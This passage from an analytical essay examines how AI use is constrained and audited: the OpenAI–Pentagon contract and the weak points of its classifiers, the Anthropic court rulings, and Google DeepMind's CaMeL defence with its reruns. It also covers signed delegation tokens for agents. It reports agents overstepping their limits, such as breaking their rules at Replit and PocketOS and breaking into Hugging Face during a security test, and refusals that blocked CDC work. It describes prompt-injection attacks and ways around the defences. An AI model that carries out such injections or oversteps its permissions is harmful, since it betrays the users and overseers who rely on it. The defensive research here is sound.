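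The agreement's surveillance terms improved within days. The original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which suggests that some monitoring was acceptable if constrained. The amendment prohibits intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses commercially bought personal data. This matters because an agency can buy location records or browsing histories from a data broker without going to a judge. OpenAI also says the department has confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement.

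But the new clauses cover surveillance only if it is intentional or deliberate. One of Amodei's concerns was that Claude would gather more about Americans than the user intended, and the clauses do little to address that risk.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks it. But the contract alone gives OpenAI no way of knowing about a breach, so OpenAI's technical claims matter more than the contract's clauses.

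### Testing the technical claims

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon or on a device near it. This is true of weapons that must react within a fraction of a second or keep working after an enemy jams their radio link. Those may be the most important cases against a capable opponent.

Other weapons can rely on a model that runs on a server instead of carrying one. The D.C. Circuit describes autonomous warfare as identifying a target, determining that the criteria for attack are satisfied, and launching the strike. A drone could send its camera images to a data centre, where a model would do the first two steps. The reply would be a few bytes long, and simple software on the drone could fire on receiving it. Or a program at headquarters could select targets from overnight satellite images and send coordinates to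 missile launchers, with no person reviewing the list.

Running a model in the cloud lets the server act as an enforcement point, because software there can inspect every query and refuse it. How well this works depends on the inspection, for which OpenAI relies on classifiers.

A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as requests for help with a weapon. It can examine the query, the model's answer and perhaps the rest of the session, but not the reason for the query unless someone has written it down. An analyst might upload a list of telephone locations and ask which phones are regularly at the same address overnight. The text is the same whether the phones belong to a foreign smuggling ring or to people who attended a protest in Ohio. If the analyst replaces the phone numbers with codes, the text no longer contains even the country prefix.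 A large surveillance programme could also consist of thousands of small questions, none of them suspicious on its own.

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of a million queries break a rule. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other queries would flag 95 breaches and 9,999 harmless queries, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine. If the server blocks every flagged query, it disrupts thousands of legitimate jobs. If it only records them, someone with access to the classified context has to review the alerts.

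This is presumably the role of the cleared staff. OpenAI promises that engineers will work with the government and that safety researchers will be "in the loop", but it does not explain what that involves. They might review alerts, approve new kinds of use, or mainly help the customer get better results. A clearance also doesn't entitle staff to see everything at that level, since access normally depends on needing the information for their jobs. An employee who found a breach could not describe it publicly or to a colleague without clearance.

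OpenAI says it can run and update its own classifiers, which would be a real improvement. But it hasn't published whether they block queries or only record them, or who receives the alerts. These details matter because Claude Gov also had software that scored prompts, and its supplier could not read the results.

OpenAI's limits are probably more enforceable than Anthropic's were on Claude Gov, because software under OpenAI's control can block a blatant request and staff on site may notice a pattern. But OpenAI says it is confident its models "cannot" power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance under this agreement. Neither the architecture nor the published clauses justify that much confidence, and OpenAI has published no independent test of either.

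### The Pentagon's objection to suppliers' limits

The Pentagon had serious reasons to dislike Anthropic's terms, the most basic being that decisions about military operations belong to an elected government. Voters can vote a president out, and Congress can question a secretary and cut a budget, so both are forums in Bovens's sense. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and the public has no comparable way to make them answer for a usage policy. Amodei accepted much of this, stating that the department and "not private companies" makes military decisions.

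Acceptable uses are also hard to list in advance. A ship under missile attack may have to fire faster than a person can decide, and few people would want to forbid that. An analyst who follows a foreign network will come across Americans in contact with it. Someone has to decide whether such cases fall under "autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance", possibly in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions, but this seems to have made matters worse. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call in real time for permission to go beyond a red line. A supplier may see that as flexibility, but to a commander it would mean that an operation might have to wait for a company to answer. Michael described it as an approval role in the operational chain. He made the declaration after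 the designation, and the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond its usage policy.

Refusals also make a tool less reliable. A tool that might refuse halfway through a job is more dangerous than one that never does the job, because commanders can't plan around the refusal and other people may already depend on the answer. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, disrupting legitimate government work until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control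 over lawful uses.

An incident in January increased these fears. An Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that media articles Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude.

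These are good grounds for choosing another supplier, but much weaker grounds for punishing a company that says openly what it will not sell. Nobody in the litigation disputed the Pentagon's right to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

"All lawful purposes" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In classified work the department's own lawyers usually decide first, and a court may never review their decision. Amodei's argument about weapons is partly a manufacturer's statement about what its product can safely do, like the load limit on a crane, and a buyer would be unwise to ignore it. His argument about surveillance is partly that the law is out of date. Congress has a much better claim than Anthropic to update it, so the Pentagon's democratic argument is strongest here. But until Congress acts, a supplier that thinks the law is inadequate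 can decline to take part.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, because challenges under one of the statutes must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed the other case in a trial court, the Northern District of California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on almost every claim. Section 3252, the statute at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Michael's memorandum of 2 March had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government had backed away from that claim by the time of the ruling. A deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic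 cannot access it, and the department tests each new model and decides when to install it.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin rejected only Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

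The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges' concern about "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

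Its statute, section 4713, covers "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which cites the company's later petition, the majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude. RedState quotes Katsas as calling this a "certainty" and as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He considered those intentions irrelevant under this statute.

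The majority also accepted that no less drastic measure was reasonably available. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude. It saw no retaliation either, because in its view the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that this contradicts the California findings. The statutes can explain the different results on supply-chain risk, but not why only one court found retaliation.

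Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and she reasoned that a general word at the end of such a list takes its meaning from the words before it. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even a lawful one.

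Henderson's worry seems justified. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off a customer for non-payment. Cutting off the government in this way would also "deny" it a service. The majority can reply that the statute still requires a threat to national security and the absence of a milder remedy, but the majority gave Hegseth considerable latitude on those conditions too.

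The restrictions that the majority called manipulation also differ from those that started the dispute. The majority relied on what Anthropic trains into Claude, while the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contract terms, which the California court found Anthropic could not enforce technically. The two can overlap, because training in broad principles may well make Claude reluctant to help with surveillance. The majority linked them by citing the department's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed. But if a refusal appears in testing before deployment, the department knows about the limitation and can decide not to buy the model.

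The ruling also affects companies that rely on architecture. OpenAI says it won't supply models without safety training and keeps full discretion over its safety software. Under the majority's definition, that would also appear to be manipulation, arguably more than Anthropic exercised over Claude Gov after delivery. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's arrangement so far, but if a classifier blocked a lawful mission, the department could make the same complaint against OpenAI and cite the ruling as precedent.

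On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before all its judges if necessary. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. According to a later article in the National Law Review, Lin's injunction stops the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation remains in force, so military contractors still have to treat the ban as binding.

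### A record of who approved which use

Neither company's terms produce evidence that an outsider could examine. For the January operation, the public record does not show which official approved the use of Claude, for what task, or under which legal authority. Months of litigation partly concerned a conversation about that use, which nobody outside the government can reconstruct. According to the Northern District of California, even the government's own file does not show whether the Anthropic executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else.

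Proof of authorisation could fill this gap without giving the supplier a veto. Suppose an intelligence unit wants to run a model over messages from a foreign smuggling network.

1. An official with the power to approve the work signs a permission. It names the unit, the set of messages, the purpose, the legal authority and an expiry date.
2. The unit's software sends this permission with each batch of queries.
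3. The server verifies the signature and the date, checks that the queries concern the named messages, and refuses the batch if anything is missing.
4. The server writes the permission, the model version and any classifier alert to a tamper-evident log.
5. An overseer with the right clearance, such as the department's inspector general or the staff of a congressional committee, keeps a copy of the latest hash and can demand the log later.

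The hash does not reveal the entries behind it, so the overseer can store it away from the network that holds the log.

This would help with the question a classifier cannot resolve, by giving it a stated purpose to compare with the data. The classifier could then raise an alert when a file approved as foreign was full of American addresses. This approach would also meet some of the Pentagon's objections, because the department would sign its own permissions and no commander would have to call a company. For missile defence, an official could approve a class of responses in advance, so that nobody had to sign anything during an attack.

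An official can still sign a permission that states a false purpose, or one so broad that an overseer learns almost nothing from it. For example, "all lawful intelligence work, until further notice" would pass every check in the list. Someone other than the signing official would have to set the required level of detail. The log would also be an attractive target for foreign spies, since it would describe what the military uses AI for.

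The Pentagon may already keep similar records in secret. Directive 3000.09 requires reviews that presumably produce documents, and Claude Gov's risk scores show that software on these networks records something about each prompt. But a risk score does not identify who approved a job, and neither OpenAI's published terms nor the California ruling's account of the facts mentions a signed record or an outside overseer with access to one.

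Such an overseer would also need the power to reject a poor record. Section 3252 already requires the secretary to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered before excluding a supplier, and why they were inadequate. Hegseth sent six identical letters about Anthropic that discussed no alternatives.

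## CaMeL: an agent design that blocks forbidden data flows

CaMeL, an agent design from Google DeepMind, uses software outside the model to record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The software blocks any action that would send the data somewhere a rule forbids. CaMeL doesn't try to recognise harmful text, whereas OpenAI's classifiers estimate whether a query breaks a rule and can be wrong. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the design, which is one of the clearest examples of architecture mode for agents. Other researchers have since rerun it, extended it and found gaps in it.

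### Why an agent cannot simply ignore instructions in what it reads

The clinic's forged invoice contained a prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that telling an agent to ignore any instructions in its e-mail fails because the user's request and the e-mail end up in the same sequence of text. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of that text and treat the rest only as information.

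Willison, a programmer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for data.

The agent can't ignore the e-mail either, because the user often wants it to act on the contents. Someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice expects it to take the amount and account number from the invoice.

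*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) lists several defences that developers have tried, including training models to give outside text less authority, repeating the user's task after the untrusted text, and filtering out suspicious passages. These generally rely on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee. The lack of a guarantee matters more here than it did at Replit and PocketOS, where agents broke their rules by accident, because an attacker can keep searching for cases that get through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences. One of them, a filter, stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt them. A sound defence therefore has to be enforced outside the model, where a misled model cannot change the outcome.

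### How CaMeL turns a request into a program

Willison had proposed part of the solution in 2023. In his "dual LLM" pattern, the model that plans never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. CaMeL adds labels on the data and an interpreter, an ordinary piece of software that runs another program line by line. It works as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. From these it writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python.
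2. The interpreter runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools, such as the one that sends e-mail.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value of the type the program specifies, such as an e-mail address. The planning model sees neither the text nor the value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
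5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the rule for that tool. The rule is a small Python function that examines the arguments and their labels, then returns either permission or a refusal, with a reason.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the labels express trust. A value the user typed counts as trusted. A value from a tool may be trusted, untrusted, or trusted only under certain conditions. For example, a calendar event's description may be trustworthy if the user wrote it, but not if someone else did.

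Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text stops an attacker from adding actions. If the user asks for a summary of recent bank transactions, the program contains no payment call, and nothing in the transaction records can insert one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) pairs 16 banking tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, this protection alone would stop the attack, because the attack requires a tool call or a file that the program for the task would never include.

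In the other 47 pairs, the program could already do what the attacker wanted. A program that pays a bill contains a payment call, so the attacker only has to change the account number. Willison acknowledges that his original pattern did not prevent this, and CaMeL's labels and rules are designed for these cases.

### Sending a document to Bob

Willison reproduces an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. A simplified program for this request might read:

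```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose that the user, Bob and two colleagues can all open and edit the notes, and that only the user and Bob have access to the document. The interpreter might then attach these labels:

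| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes file | User, Bob, two colleagues |
| `title` and `address` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, two colleagues |
| `document` | The user's drive, and the notes file that supplied its title | User, Bob |

A value computed from several others inherits all of their sources, but only the readers they have in common. For a value *z* computed from *x* and *y*, Sources(*z*) = Sources(*x*) ∪ Sources(*y*), and Readers(*z*) = Readers(*x*) ∩ Readers(*y*). Mixing a private document with a public one therefore gives a private result.

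The rule for `send_email` could allow a message if the user typed the recipient's address, or if the recipient is already permitted to read everything in the message. It would refuse all other messages.

Suppose an intruder gets into a colleague's account and plants text in the notes that makes the quarantined model return the intruder's address as Bob's. The program runs as planned until its last line, where the interpreter finds that the address came from the notes and that its owner is not permitted to read the document. It therefore blocks the e-mail, even though the attack on the quarantined model succeeded.

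Without an intruder, Bob's real address comes from the same source, and it passes only because Bob is already allowed to read the document. A rule that accepted only addresses typed by the user would have blocked the honest message too. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of such a rule, in which a program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and sends him the time of a meeting. Their system rejects the program because the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted source, even though the address is correct and nobody has tampered with anything.

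The intruder could also have changed the title of the document. The rule would block the message if Bob had no access to the substituted document, but if he had access, he would receive the wrong document without any breach of the rule.

### What reruns on AgentDojo found

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for defences against prompt injection, and Debenedetti also led its development. It simulates an office, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency, with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 test cases. Researchers count how many ordinary tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

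Several groups have rerun CaMeL on it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports an adapted run of CaMeL's published code on 629 attacked cases. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, with and without CaMeL's rules. Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested only ordinary tasks.

| Rerun | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
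|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all settings | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, rules on | 18 of 48 with each model | 0 of 588 completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, rules off | 32 of 48 and 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 completed runs |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all settings | 49 of 97 | Not tested |

With the rules on, no attack succeeded in either of the reruns that included attacks, but CaMeL completed only 30 to 51 per cent of ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that five models without any defence completed between 23 and 89 per cent, and GPT-5.5 completed the most.

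Some of CaMeL's failures come from weak planning. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and their extension of it, and under both systems 22 of the 97 programs ran but didn't do what the user wanted. They expect stronger models to do better. Many of the other failures were refusals. Both systems blocked another 17 programs, although the test included no attacks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured attacks in a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. Without a defence, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded across the five models. With CaMeL in every agent, even without rules, the average fell to 0.2 per cent. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, but this is weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as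 immunity. AgentDojo's standard attacks can therefore no longer show whether such a model needs CaMeL.

The adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* are better evidence. Of the ten defences Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

That loss may shrink as models improve. On a second benchmark, of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They ran these tests without rules, so the figures leave out honest work that a rule would refuse. A better planning model can write a better program, but a rule that refuses to use Bob's address because of where it came from would still refuse.

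### What has to hold for an action to be impossible

CaMeL makes a forbidden action impossible only if the interpreter works correctly, every action passes through it, and the rules are right. Researchers have found problems with all three conditions.

Garby and colleagues found errors in how the interpreter tracks data. In some programs a secret can influence a value without changing the value's label, because the interpreter updates labels only on the lines it runs. Inserting an untrusted value into longer text could also make the value count as trusted. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again, but the code that manages these attempts is outside the interpreter and does not track labels. A refusal can reveal a little about the data that caused it, and repeated attempts can reveal much more. These are ordinary software flaws that developers can fix once they know about them. But CaMeL came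 without a proof that no others remain, and its creators call formal verification a crucial direction for future work.

Garby and colleagues therefore built a similar system in their own small programming language, LLMbda, and used proof-checking software to verify its security properties. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. The proof still depends on a developer having labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

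Actions can also bypass the interpreter or reach it in the wrong form. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own working copy of CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator included text from the database in its written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent therefore trusted an instruction hidden in the database, and the applicants' details went to an outsider, although each agent had worked as designed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* solves this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, much as programmers do with database queries. The interpreter then blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool, and no attack succeeded against this version.

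An agent that can run its own commands and read a stray credential, as the agent at PocketOS could, can bypass any interpreter. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as a gap, because a user may paste a stranger's text into a request. A request may also explicitly give a file control over the agent, as in one AgentDojo task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran this task without rules, the planning model twice wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, and the attacks succeeded.

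Similarly, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a document that an attacker has replaced. According to Garby and colleagues, an attack of this kind was one of two that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's creators consider it outside the design's scope. The other was arguably a scoring error, since AgentDojo counted an attack as successful when the agent only quoted a hotel review. The bill attack matters more to users, who often delegate because they don't want to read the document themselves.

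### Agents that work from a screen

False information can also influence which part of a program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its programs have to allow for many possibilities, such as a login page or a cookie notice. They contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo.

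An attacker who controls part of a web page can't add a new branch, but may deceive the quarantined model about what is on the screen, so that the interpreter takes the wrong branch or clicks in the wrong place. Rules are little help here because a click at a certain point on the screen might close a window or delete a file, whereas a call to `send_email` always sends an e-mail. Foerster and colleagues tried two additional safeguards, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but their test attacks defeated both.

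Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. It used 1.88 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for) as an unprotected agent. They also adapted FIDES, a related design from Microsoft in which the planning model chooses one action at a time without seeing the results of earlier tool calls. FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because the planning model had to reprocess the full history at each step.

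### When the rules are wrong

In the banking reruns, CaMeL completed 67 to 71 per cent of tasks with its strict rules off and 37.5 per cent with them on, so the rules blocked almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Better rules would recover some of these tasks, but others require a data flow that a secure rule has to forbid, such as paying an account number taken from an unverified file.

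Garby and colleagues handle such tasks with an explicit exception, a command in their language called `endorse` that marks an untrusted value as trusted. Without `endorse`, their agent's success rate fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from 65 to 54 per cent with another. The two attacks that succeeded against the agent both depended on `endorse`, and both involved following payment instructions in a file. A reviewer can at least search the program for the command.

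Loose rules draw fewer complaints, so people are less likely to notice them. For example, an administrator might trust everything in the company calendar because refusals keep interrupting people as they schedule meetings. Anyone who can send an invitation could then supply a trusted address. CaMeL would enforce this rule as reliably as a good one, so Ma and colleagues claim protection only where the rules are correct.

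Permitted steps can also add up to harm, as with the clinic's ten small transfers. CaMeL checks one call at a time, using the arguments and labels at that moment, so requirements about a whole job are awkward to express. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with a simulated security team whose agent can disconnect a suspect computer from the network. They wrote one safe program and seven unsafe ones. In one unsafe program the agent disconnected the computer without human approval, and in another it opened an incident ticket and never resolved or escalated it. A simplified CaMeL caught one of the seven. Most of the other six were chosen because they break requirements that CaMeL's rules can't easily express, so the test confirms the gap but doesn't measure how often it matters.

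Their extension, CaMeLoT, caught all seven. Before any tool runs, it converts the program into a map of every state the program could reach, and a model checker searches all the paths through that map for rule violations. For example, a rule might require a request for approval before any disconnection. If CaMeLoT finds a violation, it can return the offending path to the planning model, which then tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT fully covered 22 of the 28 security rules that CaMeL uses in AgentDojo. Most of the rest depend on facts that are available only while the program runs. CaMeLoT also can't check whether the person who receives a request for approval will think about it.

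This last problem affects CaMeL too, because it often follows a refusal with a question to the user. For example, if the rule can't establish that an address is safe, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message. Debenedetti and colleagues, whom Willison quotes, concede that people must write and maintain the rules and that users may tire of answering. Willison adds that he has trouble thinking through security policies himself, even after two decades in the field. Signed permissions are also weaker when users approve requests out of habit.

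The wording of the question could affect the user's answer. "Send this e-mail?" is easy to approve. The interpreter has the information to show the user that the address comes from notes that four people can edit, and that the address's owner has never had access to the document. Foerster and colleagues also point out that someone can inspect the whole program before it runs. This may suit a security team, but few users will read Python code before sending Bob a document.

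Willison expected CaMeL to need good default rules and a clear user interface before it could support a general assistant. The later studies have improved security more than the default rules or the interface, and their evidence comes from simulated tasks, with rules that researchers wrote for those tasks. In June 2025, a group that included Debenedetti published simpler designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Willison quotes the paper's description of these designs as "a valuable trade-off between agent utility and security".

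### Who answers for a rule

When CaMeL allows a harmful action, asking the agent for its reasons is of little use because the interpreter was applying a rule. An investigator should instead question the person who wrote the rule and anyone who could have changed it. If the calendar rule allowed a confidential file to be sent to an outsider, the administrator made the relevant decision, possibly months earlier.

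This is an improvement on PocketOS, where Railway's records didn't show what the token was for. An interpreter can log the program, the labels on each value and the rule that allowed each call. An outsider could use such a log to establish that the address came from an invitation and that the rule treated invitations as trusted.

CaMeLoT's rules go a little further, because each can carry its author's name, a date, a status and a severity level. But the name is only text in a file, so someone could relax the rule and leave the original author's name in place. To rely on the name, an investigator would need a signature on every version or a tamper-evident log of changes.

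Someone other than a rule's author may be to blame. A supplier may write the default rules, a customer's administrator may relax them, and a user may approve an exception. If the defaults block half of a company's ordinary work, the supplier should expect administrators to loosen them and bears some responsibility for the results. An administrator who removed a rule entirely when a narrow exception would have sufficed bears more. A user who clicked "approve" on a bare question about sending an e-mail probably bears the least, since nobody had shown them where the address came from.

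## Delegation tokens: showing on whose behalf an agent acts

CaMeL's records stay inside the organisation that runs the agent. A booking site that receives an order from that agent sees only the order and the credential sent with it. The site has to work out from these whether a person or a program placed the order, on whose authority, and how far that authority went. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed signed tokens that would give the site this information. Their design extends widely used login standards, so a site could adopt it without replacing its existing systems.

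### How OAuth lets an application act for a user

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screen on which one service asks a user for access to an account at another. South and colleagues give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar gets access without learning the traveller's airline password:

1. The calendar sends the traveller's browser to the airline's authorisation server.
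2. The traveller logs in there and approves a list of permissions, or scopes, such as "read itineraries".
3. The server issues the calendar an access token, a string that represents this approval.
4. The calendar presents the token whenever it requests data, and the airline checks the token and its scopes before replying.

The token keeps working after the traveller closes the browser, which suits an agent that works while its user is away. But it is usually a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. It may identify the traveller and the calendar application, but if the calendar company adds an agent, the airline cannot tell from the token whether the traveller pressed a button or the agent decided to act.

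Some agents don't use OAuth. *Position* (2025), the conference version of South and colleagues' paper, describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser and stored the user's login cookies there. A login cookie is a small piece of data that a site uses to recognise a logged-in visitor, and the site receives the same cookie from the agent as it would have from the user. South and colleagues call this method insecure because it limits the user's ability to withdraw access, restrict permissions or audit the agent's actions.

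The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates a user is indistinguishable from that user wherever the token is valid. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the agent and the user.

### Separate tokens for the user, the agent and the permission

South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth in which an identity provider (such as Google or an employer's login system) confirms who a user is. They propose that an agent present three tokens together.

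| Token | Who issues it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The identity provider, after the user logs in | Who the user is |
| Agent-ID token | The identity provider, after someone registers the agent | Which agent this is, with optional details of its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | That this user permits this agent to act, within which limits and until when |

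The delegation token contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, so attaching Ines's permission to a different agent would create a detectable mismatch.

The paper is inconsistent about who creates the delegation token. In the main text the user signs it, but in an appendix the identity provider issues it to signify the user's approval. A signature from a key that only the user holds is evidence against the user, whereas the provider's signature is evidence that the provider recorded an approval. A user who denies giving that approval can challenge the provider's records. Few employees have their own signing key, so in most workplaces the provider would probably sign the token.

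### Booking a business trip

Suppose Ines, an engineer, asks her firm's AI travel agent to book her a flight to Lisbon to meet a client. The firm runs its own identity provider.

1. **Issue.** Ines logs in and receives an ID token. The agent already has its agent-ID token, because the firm registered it on installation. Ines signs a delegation token that allows one return flight from a named booking site, for up to 400 euros, until Friday at 18:00.
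2. **Presentation.** The agent sends the three tokens with its order. It also signs the order with its own key, so that a thief who copies the tokens cannot use them from another program.
3. **Verification.** The site verifies the signatures, compares the hashes, and checks that it trusts the firm's provider and that the permission is still valid. It then compares the flight with the limits. An economy ticket for 390 euros passes and a business-class ticket for 1,200 euros does not.
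4. **Expiry.** After Friday at 18:00 the site refuses the token, and nobody has to do anything to bring this about.
5. **Revocation.** If the client cancels on Wednesday, Ines withdraws the permission. The delegation token contains an address where the site can ask whether she has done so, and the site has to ask before it sells the ticket.

As with the clinic's bank, valid signatures don't block an order that exceeds the limits unless the site also compares the order with those limits. South and colleagues acknowledge that their design partly depends on outside parties to enforce restrictions. At PocketOS, a token that recorded its purpose would have shown what Crane had permitted, but it would have saved the database only if Railway's software had checked the deletion against that purpose.

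Revocation reduces privacy because the identity provider learns where an agent is active each time a site asks about its token. An employer may be entitled to know that about a business trip, but a private user might not want Google to have a list of every service an agent contacts. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, the Verifiable Credentials standard, which lets an agent present signed facts without going through a central provider each time and reveal only those the site needs. They add that the standard would need further work to match OpenID Connect's established support for revocation.

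Their paper is a proposal and does not test a working system. The conference version mentions prototypes by others, mostly for MCP (Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools) and A2A (Google's protocol for communication between agents). These prototypes focused on login and basic scopes and did little to identify individual agents.

### Adding a sub-agent

The travel agent now passes the hotel booking to a second agent, which specialises in hotels. If it simply handed over its own credentials, the hotel's site could not tell the two agents apart. Token exchange, the 2020 standard, offers a better way. The hotel agent sends the authorisation server the token it received, which represents Ines, together with a token that identifies the hotel agent itself. The server checks both and can issue a new one:

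```
{
  "sub": "ines",
  "scope": "hotel:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` (subject) is Ines, whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` (actor) identifies the agent now acting, and the inner one identifies the agent that delegated to it. Each further delegation adds another nested `act`.

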